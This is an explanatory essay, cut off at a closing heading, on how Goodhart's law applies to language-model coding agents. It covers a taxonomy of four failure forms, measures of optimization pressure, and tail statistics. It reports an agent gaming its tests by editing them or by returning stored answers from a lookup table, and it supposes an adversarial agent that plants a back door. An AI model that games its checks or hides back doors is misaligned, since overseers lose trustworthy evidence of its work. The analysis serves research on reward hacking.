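# Which forms of Goodhart's law can today's language-model agents exhibit?

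## Four ways a measure can stop tracking a goal

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once people use it as a target. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and people have since applied it to school exams, hospital statistics and citation counts. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) apply it to the scores they use to train and choose their systems. A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, that works through a task in many steps and can run commands and change files. Agents that write software sometimes raise their scores by rewriting the tests that grade them or by storing the expected answers. Goodhart's law doesn't specify how a score stops tracking a goal. This can happen through at least four mechanisms, and a remedy for one may be useless or harmful against another.

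In 1975 Charles Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, wrote, partly as a joke, that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it to control something. Economists had estimated seemingly stable relations between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, and central banks had begun to use them to guide policy. In the early 1970s those relations broke down in most developed countries, and the worst breakdown usually affected whichever definition of money the central bank had picked as its preferred indicator.

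In December 2017 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, split Goodhart's law into regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial forms in a post called *Goodhart Taxonomy*. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) expanded the post into a paper, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, with simple models and several subtypes. They concede that their categories do not match what Goodhart and others originally discussed, because nobody had stated the earlier versions formally.

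### A coding agent and its tests

Suppose a developer asks an agent to write a database program that answers SQL queries. The agent receives a written specification, some starter code and automated tests that it may run any number of times. Separate tests check that the program can select rows from a table, join two tables and group rows. The developer's goal is a database that works for its users. The proxy, the measurable stand-in for that goal, is the share of tests the program passes.

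*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) contains 30 programming tasks of this kind, including the SQL database. Each task also has held-out tests, which the agent never sees. For the database, these tests combine features that the visible tests check one at a time. For example, a single query may join two tables, group the result by a column from the join, and then filter the groups. The specification already requires support for such queries, so a program that meets it should pass both suites. The held-out pass rate therefore serves as an estimate of the goal, though no finite set of tests can prove that a program works in every situation.

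Optimization pressure is how strongly a process favours outcomes with high proxy values over those it would otherwise produce. It can take the form of selection or intervention. Selection means choosing among outcomes by their proxy value without changing how that value is produced. For example, a developer might run the agent twenty times and keep the database with the best test score. An outer search loop is a program that automates this by running an agent many times and keeping or refining the highest-scoring attempts. Intervention means changing the proxy or its causes directly, such as by rewriting a test so that it always passes. Fixing a bug is also an intervention, but an unobjectionable one, because it raises the score by making the database better.

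Manheim and Garrabrant write G for the goal and M for the metric, their word for the proxy. Every possible state of the world has a value of G and a value of M. Someone who cannot observe G sets a threshold for M and allows only the states above it. In the database case, a state is a finished program and the threshold is the pass mark.

### Regressional Goodhart: noise in the proxy

The simplest model says that the proxy equals the goal plus random noise:

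M = G + noise

A program with a high M probably has a high G, and probably also favorable noise in its score. Selecting on M selects for both, so the chosen program's G is lower than its M suggests.

Some of the noise in a test suite comes from its size. The tasks in *SpecBench* have 59 visible tests on average. If those were a random draw from the queries that users will send, a database that handles 80% of queries would score 80% on average, with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between one draw of tests and the next. Now imagine that the agent's attempts vary in true quality around a mean of 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 5. If both follow a normal distribution (the familiar bell curve), the best estimate of the goal for a program with score m is

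E[G | M = m] = 60 + 10² / (10² + 5²) × (m − 60) = 60 + 0.8 × (m − 60)

The developer should expect 80% from a program that scores 85%. If the noise were as large as the spread in quality, the factor would fall from 0.8 to 0.5 and the estimate to 72.5%. Noise is no more likely to raise one program's score than another's, but the overestimate appears because the developer picks the winner after seeing the scores. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse or the winner's curse.

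Garrabrant considers this by far the most benign of the four forms and also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal differ at all. A higher score still goes with a higher expected value of the goal, so the developer should still choose the top-scoring program but expect it to do less well than its score suggests. The developer can estimate the gap by scoring the chosen program on a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first proxy's errors. Held-out tests are meant to serve as that second proxy.

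Whether to take the top score depends on the shape of the noise. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of open problems about agents that are part of the world they act on, gives an artificial example. The goal value is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy is equally likely to be exactly 10 above it or 10 below it. An option with a proxy value of 8 almost certainly has a goal value of −2, because the only alternative, 18, practically never occurs. By the same reasoning, an option with a proxy value of −8 almost certainly has a goal value of 2. The option with the lower score is therefore better, and someone who knows the distribution of the noise can correct for it and choose that option.

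### Extremal Goodhart: a relation that ends at a boundary

In the regressional model, the goal and the proxy are related in the same way everywhere. Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches unusual states where this relation no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two subtypes of extremal Goodhart.

The subtype called model insufficiency arises when someone learns an approximate relation from ordinary cases and leaves out terms that were small in those cases. Suppose the developer has noticed that when human programmers write databases, the ones that pass the single-feature tests nearly always handle combined queries too. This rule of thumb omits how well the parts of a program share information with one another, which hardly varied among the programs the developer has seen. It may vary a great deal among thousands of programs built in very different ways, and strong selection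 on the test score can lead to programs for which this omitted factor decides whether the database works.

In a change of regime, the developer may have learned the ordinary relation perfectly well, but a different relation applies beyond some boundary a:

G = M + x where M ≤ a  
G = M + y where M > a

A faulty test would create such a boundary. Suppose one of 59 tests has a wrong expected answer. A correct database then passes at most 58, and only programs that reproduce the mistake get a perfect score. Those programs may score 59 because they closely fit the tests, in which case what the developer learned about scores of 58 and below is a poor guide to a score of 59. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds faster than its makers designed it for.

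Garrabrant illustrates the extremal form with a proxy and a goal that are correlated normal variables, each measured in standard deviations from its average. The example excludes points outside a large circle around the origin as infeasible. If we draw points at random and keep the one with the highest proxy value, drawing more points at first tends to improve both the proxy and the goal. With enough draws, though, the winner lies close to the point on the circle with the highest proxy value, where the goal is only average. If the correlation is 0.8, the trend line leaves the circle at about 78% of the largest possible proxy value. Past that proxy value, the edge of the circle determines which point wins, and the correlation hardly matters.

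The correlation across ordinary points is real in this case, and no one is cheating. Extreme points are so rare that a few terrible ones would barely change the correlation coefficient. A developer could therefore measure a strong correlation between visible and held-out scores over a thousand ordinary programs and learn very little about the best-scoring program in a million. Demski and Garrabrant compare the difference between the regressional and extremal forms to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation.

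Garrabrant separates the two forms by removing the circle. With correlated normal variables and no boundary, only regressional Goodhart remains. At a correlation of 0.8, programs 2 standard deviations above average on the proxy average 1.6 above on the goal, and programs 6 above on the proxy average 4.8 above on the goal. The shortfall grows, but more selection always raises the average result on the goal. A held-out score that lags behind the visible score is therefore not a sign of an extremal effect. A held-out score that levels off or falls while the visible score still climbs is better evidence, provided that selection alone produced the climb. It is still not conclusive, because in the plus-or-minus-10 example the goal can fall as the proxy rises even though the relation between them never changes. Garrabrant's test compares idealized models, so applying it to real agents requires assumptions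 about the noise.

The distinction affects which program a developer should choose. The top-scoring program is normally the best choice when the effects are purely regressional. For extremal effects, Garrabrant recommends an option with a high score, but not one so high that it comes from a domain drastically different from the one where the proxy worked.

### Causal Goodhart: setting the measure directly

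Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention raises the proxy by some means other than advancing the goal. A working database causes its tests to pass, so the pass rate is evidence of quality, but it stops being evidence if somebody raises it another way. Manheim and Garrabrant describe several places to intervene in a causal chain. The simplest intervention is to set the metric directly, as when a teacher changes the grades on a test. The pupils have learned nothing more, and the grades no longer show who learned what.

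The agent could do the same by opening the test file and replacing each check with one that always succeeds. In the notation of causal inference, E[G | M = 100%] is the average quality of databases that happen to pass every test, which is presumably high. E[G | do(M = 100%)] is the average quality of databases after someone has forced the score to 100%. If the agent forces the score by editing the test file, the databases don't change, so this average is just E[G], their average quality before the edit, and an empty file would score as well as an excellent database.

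If an agent edits the tests, the score no longer measures the program's quality, even if the program is ordinary and the developer understands exactly how tests relate to quality. This failure doesn't depend on noise or extreme values.

Garrabrant also gives a test for causal Goodhart, which goes away if one samples a world with a large proxy value instead of intervening to bring that value about. To apply this to the database, the developer would collect programs whose authors had no access to the tests, run the tests on all of them, and keep those that pass everything. If these turn out to be good databases while the agent's fully passing ones are bad, the problem lies in how the agent obtained its score. The result depends on where the sample comes from, however. An outer search loop only selects among attempts, but if some of them contain edited tests, it will pick those for their high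 scores and so pass on the earlier intervention.

In 2017 Garrabrant wrote that he could not think of a good AI example of the causal form, because he thought most AI systems did not act in the kind of environment where it would be a problem. He said that choosing between algorithms by their results on some test inputs is safe from it, since the choice does not affect how an algorithm performs. That was how most people used tests in machine learning at the time. An agent with write access to the folder that holds its own tests, however, can change its results by editing the tests.

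### Adversarial Goodhart: a second agent with its own goal

The three models so far need only one party with a goal. Adversarial Goodhart needs a second party, an agent with a different goal that exploits the proxy the first party relies on. In Garrabrant's model, the two goals compete for the same resources. If the developer chooses by test score and the agent knows it, the agent has a reason to make high test scores coincide with what it wants, which stops them from coinciding with what the developer wants.

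In the database example, an agent might want to get a hidden back door into the developer's systems. It makes sure that the version with the back door scores best on the tests, so the developer installs that version.

Manheim and Garrabrant express one such case in two equations:

M(developer) = G(developer) + X  
M(agent) = G(agent) × X

Here X is anything that raises the developer's metric without serving the developer's goal, such as code that fits the visible tests and little else. The agent acts first, favouring programs for which the product of its own success, G(agent), and X is large. If X varies around zero, a large product does not indicate a high G(agent) across all possible programs, because a negative X reverses the sign. But the developer then keeps the programs with high test scores, which tend to have a high X. Among these, a large product does go with a high G(agent), so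 the developer's own selection helps the agent succeed.

The adversarial form has no statistical pattern of its own. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, the second agent can worsen regressional noise, steer selection into an extremal region or intervene causally. A case is adversarial because of who acts and for what purpose, which a table of test scores does not show. Manheim and Garrabrant classify the teacher who alters grades as causal Goodhart, assuming that the goal at stake is the teacher's own, but they note that it becomes a different case if the teacher is an agent working under somebody else's rules.

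### Reward hacking names a behaviour

Most reports about coding agents use the terms "reward hacking" or "specification gaming" and seldom mention the four forms. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) defined specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes reward hacking as finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward, and sorts cases by whether the flaw lies in the scoring rule or in an environment that allows too much. This distinction helps a developer decide what to repair, but it does not identify the mechanism, since selection and intervention can both exploit a bad scoring rule.

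Definitions of reward hacking also differ on whether the agent must do worse on the true goal. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) counts every edit to the test files as reward hacking, even when the agent's answer was correct. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites a formal definition under which optimizing the proxy must lower expected performance on the true objective. An agent that disables a test but still delivers a sound database has committed reward hacking under the first definition but not the second. Under either definition, the edit broke the link between score and goal, so the score was no longer evidence that the database was sound.

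Conversely, the same result can have different origins. Suppose a developer receives a database that passes all the visible tests but fails when users combine features. If a search loop kept the luckiest of many mediocre attempts, the failure is regressional. If the loop pushed into a class of programs whose parts work only in isolation, the failure is extremal. If the agent replaced the expected answers in the test file, the failure is causal, and if it did so to serve some aim of its own, the failure is adversarial as well. Lists of observed behaviours narrow the possibilities somewhat. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), for instance, separates tampering with the tests from writing code that branches on the names or sample inputs of visible tests. But these labels don't identify what kind of pressure produced the behaviour or whether anyone then selected for it.

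Zhao and colleagues measure all of this with a single number, the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, which they call the reward hacking gap. Two of their cases show that this number does not distinguish between very different causes. One of the databases passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones, a gap of 65 points. It had a separate piece of code for each SQL feature, and each piece worked on its own, but no information passed between them. Zhao and colleagues do not consider this deliberate. On another task, building a C compiler, OpenAI's coding agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each test program and returned the stored output, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

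The table fits the causal definition well because it raised the score without compiling anything. Selection also contributed, since the agent had written a genuine compiler earlier in the same run that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones, and the outer search loop selected the table over it for its higher score. The database is harder to place. A weak programmer who had never seen the tests might also write isolated pieces of code, in which case the gap would mostly reflect what the visible tests fail to cover. To call it extremal, we would want the scores of many other attempts and some sign that the held-out pass rate stopped rising, or fell, as selection moved towards the highest visible scores.

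## How much optimization each form needs

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four forms start to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power, roughly in the order regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. If so, an agent that makes only a handful of attempts at the database should show almost only regressional effects. Testing this order requires a measure of optimization pressure, and the several that exist can give very different results for the same agent.

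### Candidates, bits and nats

The simplest measure of optimization is the number of candidates, n, from which a process keeps the highest-scoring one. Researchers call this process best-of-n selection. Keeping the highest-scoring of twenty databases is best-of-20.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a more general measure in *Measuring Optimization Power*. The measure, in bits, is log2(1/p), where p is the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as preferred as the one achieved. The second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits (an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*), and a one-in-a-million outcome scores 19.9. The winner of n random draws typically falls in about the top 1/n of outcomes, so best-of-n supplies roughly log2 n bits. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that bits measure how hard an outcome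 is to find, not how good it is. Ten extra bits of selection might raise a pass rate by forty points or by one.

A third measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, compares the outputs of an optimized process with those of the model it started from. It is the logarithm of each output's new probability divided by its old probability, averaged over the outputs of the new process, and it is zero if the probabilities haven't changed. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

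For best-of-n the calculation is short. Let u be an output's rank by score among everything the model might produce, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. An ordinary draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, while the winner of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). The average of log u among winners is −1/n, so the average logarithm of the density is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

| Candidates (n) | Bits (log2 n) | KL in nats |
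|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 16 | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 15.9 | 10.0 |

The formula is exact only if outputs never tie or repeat. Otherwise it is an upper bound, and *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes a closer estimate that uses the probability of the selected output. Ties matter for test suites. If half of an agent's attempts pass every test, selecting from a thousand attempts at best yields a random passing program. The divergence is then 0.7 nats, far below the 5.9 in the table.

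### Why KL does not compare methods

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning had a far higher KL for a similar gain. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model, whereas each step of reinforcement learning builds on the previous one, and its KL from that model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some changes to a model increase KL but are unrelated to the score, and a very small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour a great deal. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL is useful for tracking a single method's progress but should not be used to compare methods.

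*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a counterexample small enough to check by hand. A model produces three outputs with equal probability. All three are worthless, but the proxy gives one of them a score of 1, so the model's average score is 0.33 too high. Raising the probability of one of the other two outputs to 70%, and lowering the remaining two to 15% each, moves the model 0.28 nats from its original distribution and reduces the overestimate to 0.15. Raising the overrated output to 40% instead, by lowering the probability of one of the others, moves the model only 0.013 nats and increases the overestimate to 0.40.

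If the proxy's errors all lie within a range of width M, a KL divergence of d nats can change the average error by at most M√(d/2). Best-of-20 sampling already reaches 2 nats, where this limit equals M and is no longer informative, because the average error could not change by more than M anyway.

Even the direction of the comparison matters. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives the divergence of the starting model from the best-of-n model, which is n − 1 − log n, or 992 nats for n = 1,000.

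### Training, deliberation and outer search

A language-model agent is under optimization pressure from three sources, and counting its attempts at the current task measures only part of that pressure.

During reinforcement learning, a coding agent attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever it did in the runs that scored well. The model learns little from each run. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) sets out the usual argument for this: the model gets one number, often just success or failure, at the end of a run that may be hundreds of thousands of tokens (word fragments) long, while ordinary pretraining gives feedback on every token. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information. But what the model learns accumulates in its weights over a great many runs, so if a shortcut works on many tasks, training reinforces it on all of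 them.

Deliberation is the search an agent does within one run. The agent writes code, runs the tests, reads the failures and revises. The candidates are hard to count because the agent may consider and reject plans that never become programs, and each revision starts from the last one.

The third source is an outer search loop. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) describes ten automated systems for research and software. One of them, Glia, designs scheduling rules for servers that run language models. It may use 15 simulation runs, or 100 in a version that runs several independent copies and returns the best result. AlphaEvolve, which searches for better algorithms, needs thousands of samples from its language models, and its predecessor FunSearch needed millions. If the samples were independent draws, Glia's search would supply about 4 bits with 15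 runs and 7 bits with 100, AlphaEvolve's would supply about 10 to 13 bits, and FunSearch's would supply at least 20.

AlphaEvolve, however, builds new programs from earlier high scorers, so its draws are not independent. A loop that keeps the best of ten modifications in each of ten rounds evaluates only 100 programs. If each round's winner is a one-in-ten improvement regardless of what came before, the final program comes from a sequence with a one-in-ten-billion chance, or 33 bits of optimization. Akhbari uses the total number of evaluated runs to judge how likely the proxy is to overrate the winner, and warns that spreading a budget over more generations does not necessarily reduce this risk.

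Optimization pressure from training can also show up in a later run that involves hardly any search. A worked example in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a model with three possible answers, the worst of which has a 2% probability and the highest proxy score. Best-of-n sampling would need 35 attempts for an even chance of including that answer. Training on the same proxy makes the answer more likely, and if training raised its probability to 50%, it would turn up in half of all single attempts. Such an attempt shows zero optimization relative to the trained model, but the answer is 25 times as likely as it was before training, a shift of nearly 5 bits.

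Yudkowsky drew a related distinction for the chess computer Deep Blue: its programmers optimized once, when they built it, but it had to search afresh in every game. A language model can need less search when training has already found the behaviour. Wahi notes that weight updates can make behaviour that was once extremely unlikely available across many inputs. An agent that edits the test file at the first failure may therefore be searching very weakly while repeating a habit that strong optimization in training selected. The record of that one run would not show whether the edit came from search during the run or from a habit learned in training.

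### Goodhart's Curse and the three levels

The expectation that stronger optimization does more damage is older than the four-way taxonomy. In *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the explainer website Arbital, Yudkowsky combined Goodhart's law with the optimizer's curse. He argued that optimizing a proxy U for a true value V selects for places where U exceeds V, even if the optimizer is neutral about V, because overestimates are unusually common among very high values of U. A more powerful optimizer searches a larger space and so finds smaller loopholes. Methods that never list their options, such as following the slope of a score uphill, still select implicitly and have the same problem.

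According to the article, nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse. The article credits Garrabrant with an awkward exception, correlated normal variables with no boundary. So the curse is a reason to expect trouble as optimization pressure grows, but we can't tell from it how much pressure is needed.

In *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, a forerunner of *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant tried to separate the curse's mechanisms. The first level is regression to the mean, later called the regressional form. The second, later called the extremal form, occurs when selection "optimizes away" the correlation between proxy and goal. In his example, the proxy is drawn at random from the whole numbers 0 to 1,000. The goal equals the proxy, except that it is 0 when the proxy is 1,000. The two are strongly correlated overall, but with best-of-n, the average goal value peaks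 at about 940 with around 31 draws and falls to about 370 with 1,000 draws.

The third level became the adversarial form. The second level makes the adversarial form easier, because the adversary has to make its aim coincide with the proxy only in the few extreme cases the selector will pick.

The third of these levels can take very little optimization, although the levels look like steps on one scale. Garrabrant illustrates it with a programmer, paid by the line, who writes a script that generates useless code so that he can slack off. The script is also an intervention on the measure, which the three levels did not cover. Garrabrant later marked the post as deprecated and recommended the taxonomy, which added the causal form.

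### Where the ordering fails

Regressional Goodhart needs the least optimization, starting with a choice between just two candidates. With the spread and noise assumed earlier for the database, the better-scoring of two programs looks about 1.3 percentage points better than it is, and the best-scoring of sixteen looks about 4 points better. In robot control, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) finds that selection increasingly favours overrated candidates as the number of candidates grows, in tests with up to 75.

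A little optimization can still do substantial harm. Arbital's article describes ten actions, five worth $10 with estimates that are typically off by $2, and five worth −$20 with estimates that are typically off by $100. About nine times in ten, one of the bad actions has the highest estimate. Picking the highest of ten estimates applies just over 3 bits of optimization.

Extremal effects appear only when selection leaves the familiar region, so the optimization they need depends on how far away the region's edge is. Wahi computes two cases with the same five outputs and the same true values, changing only where the proxy errs. In the first, the proxy overrates two poor outputs that the model produces a combined 4% of the time. The average true value under best-of-n starts at 0.31, peaks at 0.68 with eight candidates (3 bits of selection) and falls to 0.10 by a thousand, which fits the extremal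 pattern. In the second, the proxy overrates the model's most common output, which is worthless. Choosing the higher-scoring of two candidates then cuts the average from 0.31 to 0.18. This immediate decline comes from the proxy's error on ordinary outputs, so it is not extremal.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) describes four ways that performance on the goal can change as selection strengthens: it may improve throughout, improve and then decline, decline and then improve, or decline from the start. A decline when selection appears weak therefore doesn't prove that selection was actually strong.

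The order is better supported when the proxy's errors are rare in a known starting distribution. Demski and Garrabrant describe quantilization, which limits optimization pressure by choosing at random from the top fraction f of a trusted set of options. If the proxy overrates that set by c on average, the worst case is that all the error is in the top fraction, so the chosen option is overrated by at most c/f on average. Each further bit of selection halves f and doubles this limit. If visible tests overrate ordinary programs by half a percentage point, a choice from the top sixteenth could be overrated by 8 points on average. For the top thousandth, the limit is 500 points, which is meaningless because a score can't be overrated by more than 100. The limit applies only to choices from the trusted distribution, so a developer who trusts a base model's outputs cannot assume it holds for an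 agent that reinforcement learning has since changed.

Causal Goodhart doesn't belong on this scale because it requires a usable action rather than a particular amount of optimization. An agent with write access to the tests can edit them on its first attempt, whereas selecting among a billion databases written without access to the tests will not produce an edited test file. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, a person carries an umbrella to make it rain, which takes little optimization. More optimization pressure can still help an agent find a usable action, especially if the developer has blocked the obvious routes, but an agent that can see and change the test file may not need to search. Manheim and Garrabrant also note that extreme interventions can work less well than moderate ones.

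Measuring optimization in bits can also mislead here. If one ordinary program in a thousand passes every test, an agent that forces a perfect score has achieved about 10 bits of optimization, even if it compared no alternatives. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post distinguishes power, which is visible in the result, from effort or pressure, which depends on the search that produced it. An agent that edits a test can show high power with almost no effort.

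For the adversarial form, an agent needs a goal that differs from the developer's and some idea of how the developer will choose. It may not need to optimize much itself. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, "even weak selection" by one agent can hijack another's choice. Demski and Garrabrant put this form last partly because adversaries would wait until testing is over, and partly because only a powerful search can produce an adversary within a system. The second reason doesn't apply when the adversary already exists, like the aspiring basketball players in *Goodhart Taxonomy* who lie about their height.

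*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional and extremal forms are defined statistically, while the adversarial form is defined by the presence of agents. This difference would explain why it is hard to rank the forms in a single order by how much optimization they need. The writer held the objection only tentatively and later mostly came to accept the difference. It may be a minor criticism of the categories, but it matters to anyone who wants to infer the mechanism from the amount of optimization pressure.

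### What "weakly optimizing" can mean

People may mean different things when they call today's agents weak optimizers, and not all of those claims are true of agents in late 2026.

They may mean that the agent compares few candidates. That is true of a single run in which a coding agent writes one program and revises it a few times, but not of a system like AlphaEvolve, where an outer loop compares thousands. Even an agent that compares few candidates in one run may have undergone heavy selection during training.

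Another possible meaning is that optimization has moved the agent only a short distance from its starting model. This reasonably describes best-of-4 applied to an unchanged model, but it is doubtful for agents trained with extensive reinforcement learning, given how far that method moved models, as measured by KL divergence, in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. A developer who has access only to the finished agent cannot measure the distance.

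An optimizer can also be weak because its capabilities are limited. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, in a formal model, that a suitable imperfect proxy can improve on current performance if the agent's capabilities are constrained enough. In the same model, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an enormous amount of information about the true goal. In 2022, Gao and colleagues judged that their models were too weak in this sense to use adversarial strategies. Agents that run commands, read the tests and write a 2,900-line table of stored answers are no longer that weak, at least when the shortcut is so easy to reach. They may still be too weak to reach the catastrophic states in the formal result.

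Finally, an agent may act without searching much. *Selection vs Control* argues that the word "optimizer" covers two different things. A selection process can try out options and discard the bad ones, while a controller, such as a thermostat, acts directly on a world that it cannot reset. Coding agents do both. They can test a change and undo it, but they also send messages and alter outside systems, which they may not be able to undo. An agent that responds to a failing test by rewriting the test, without considering any alternative, does little searching, but that doesn't make its score more trustworthy.

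## Regressional effects: choosing the attempt that scores best

A score can mislead even when the agent doesn't tamper with its tests. If an agent honestly writes a hundred databases and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, that database will usually be worse than its score suggests. How much worse depends on how the errors in the score are distributed, and for some distributions the developer gains almost nothing by choosing by score.

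### The best of a hundred attempts

Take the regressional model, M = G + noise, with the goal and the noise independent and normally distributed. Measure both from their averages, and call their variances a and b. If a program has score m and goal value g, its noise must be exactly m − g. The relative likelihood of that combination is the product of two bell curves:

exp(−g² / 2a) × exp(−(m − g)² / 2b)

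As a function of g, this product is itself a bell curve, so its average lies at its peak. The peak is where g/a = (m − g)/b, which gives

E[G | M = m] = m × a / (a + b)

This formula gives the factor of 0.8 used earlier for the database. If the goal and the noise have equal variances, the factor is one half, because by symmetry each accounts for half the score on average.

If both variances are 1, the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's score averages about 3.55. On average, half of that score, about 1.77, is goal value and the other half is luck.

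| Candidates | Winner's proxy value | Winner's goal value | Best goal value in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 |

Choosing from more attempts keeps raising the goal, but only half as fast as it raises the proxy score. Because of the noise, choosing the best of 100 attempts by the proxy gives about the same result as choosing the best of 16 by the goal itself.

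The proxy becomes less useful for telling good candidates apart. Its correlation with the goal is 0.71 across all candidates but about 0.30 among the top 1% by score, because their scores are similar while their luck still varies widely.

### Errors with heavy tails

These results depend on how quickly the bell curve falls off. Of the values at least 4 standard deviations above average, fewer than 1% are also at least 5 above. A very high score therefore most likely comes from a good program combined with good luck, because extreme quality or extreme luck is too rare.

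A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. When the noise is heavy-tailed and the goal isn't, a very high score most likely comes from an ordinary program whose score was inflated by a huge error. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) showed that very strong selection then yields no expected gain in the goal.

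For example, the goal can stay normal with variance 1 while the noise follows Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. This distribution looks like a bell curve, but its density far from the center falls only with the fourth power of the distance. The expected goal value is 0.8 for a candidate with a score of 2, peaks at about 1.0 for scores between 3 and 4, then drops to 0.8 at 5, 0.4 at 10 and 0.2 at 20. With normal noise of the same variance, the expected goal value would be 2.5 at a score of 10 and 5 at 20. About one candidate in a thousand scores above 10, so an outer search loop of ordinary size could reach scores where the expected goal value is falling.

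*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the exact conditions under which the expected goal value returns to the average for unselected candidates as the required score rises. The goal and the error must be independent, the error must be subexponential (slightly stronger than heavy-tailed), and the goal's tail must be lighter than the error's by more than a linear factor. If the error's tail instead falls off faster than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the expected goal value grows without limit. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for the first case, since Thomas and Kwa note that selection never does worse on average than a random choice as long as the error is independent of the goal.

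Limiting the KL divergence from the starting model does not help against such errors. With the t-distributed scores above, a model could raise its average score by at least 10 by producing outputs that score above 1,000 in 1% of cases, which requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. It could achieve the same with about 0.002 nats by producing outputs that score above 100,000 in 0.01% of cases. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, the average can be made arbitrarily high at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with hardly any change in the goal if the goal itself is light-tailed.

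In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates. Further selection becomes useless if this correlation approaches zero, which they call the weak version of Goodhart's law, and harmful if it turns negative, which they call the strong version. When errors are normally distributed, the effect is very weak because the correlation falls extremely slowly. If the goal is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected goal value rises to a plateau as selection tightens. If the error follows a power law instead, the expected goal value rises, then falls sharply back to where it started.

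For errors of this last kind, they suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the overall correlation. With a correlation of 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14%. Choosing from the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. But when the goal also follows a power law, the harm may start much later, after about 22 bits of selection in one of their examples. If the goal's tail is heavier than the error's, the proxy becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

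All of these results assume that a program's error has nothing to do with its quality, which is doubtful for software. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. For normal variables with covariance c between goal and error, the factor a/(a + b) becomes

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

With the earlier database figures (standard deviations of 10 points for quality and 5 for noise), the factor is 0.8 if quality and noise are independent. If better programs also tend to get more favorable noise, with a correlation of 0.5, the factor falls to 0.71. With a correlation of −0.5, the factor is 1, so the winner's score needs no discount.

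Majka and El-Mhamdi also base their categories on what happens to the goal. They call the normal case "benign" because the goal keeps improving although the correlation fades. "Weak" means that the goal stays below some limit short of its maximum, and "strong" means that it falls to its minimum. Under these definitions, independent power-law errors with a bounded goal are weak, whereas El-Mhamdi and Hoang call them strong. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong form, the worst candidates have the largest errors, so a search for the highest scores finds the worst candidates. This case is a concern for developers if broken programs are the most likely to trigger a bug in the scoring code.

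There is little evidence about the tails of real scores. Kwa and colleagues examined one small and one medium-sized reward model, trained to predict human ratings of text. The models' scores looked roughly normally distributed, except for one ambiguous result on random text. Yet experiments by Gao and colleagues had shown that reward models of this general kind can be over-optimized. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the models' errors are not independent of quality. Pass rates cannot have a heavy tail in the strict sense because no program can score above 100%. A measure of how many times faster new code runs has no such limit, and a timing bug can make a slow program look a thousand times faster.

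### Sampling until the tests pass

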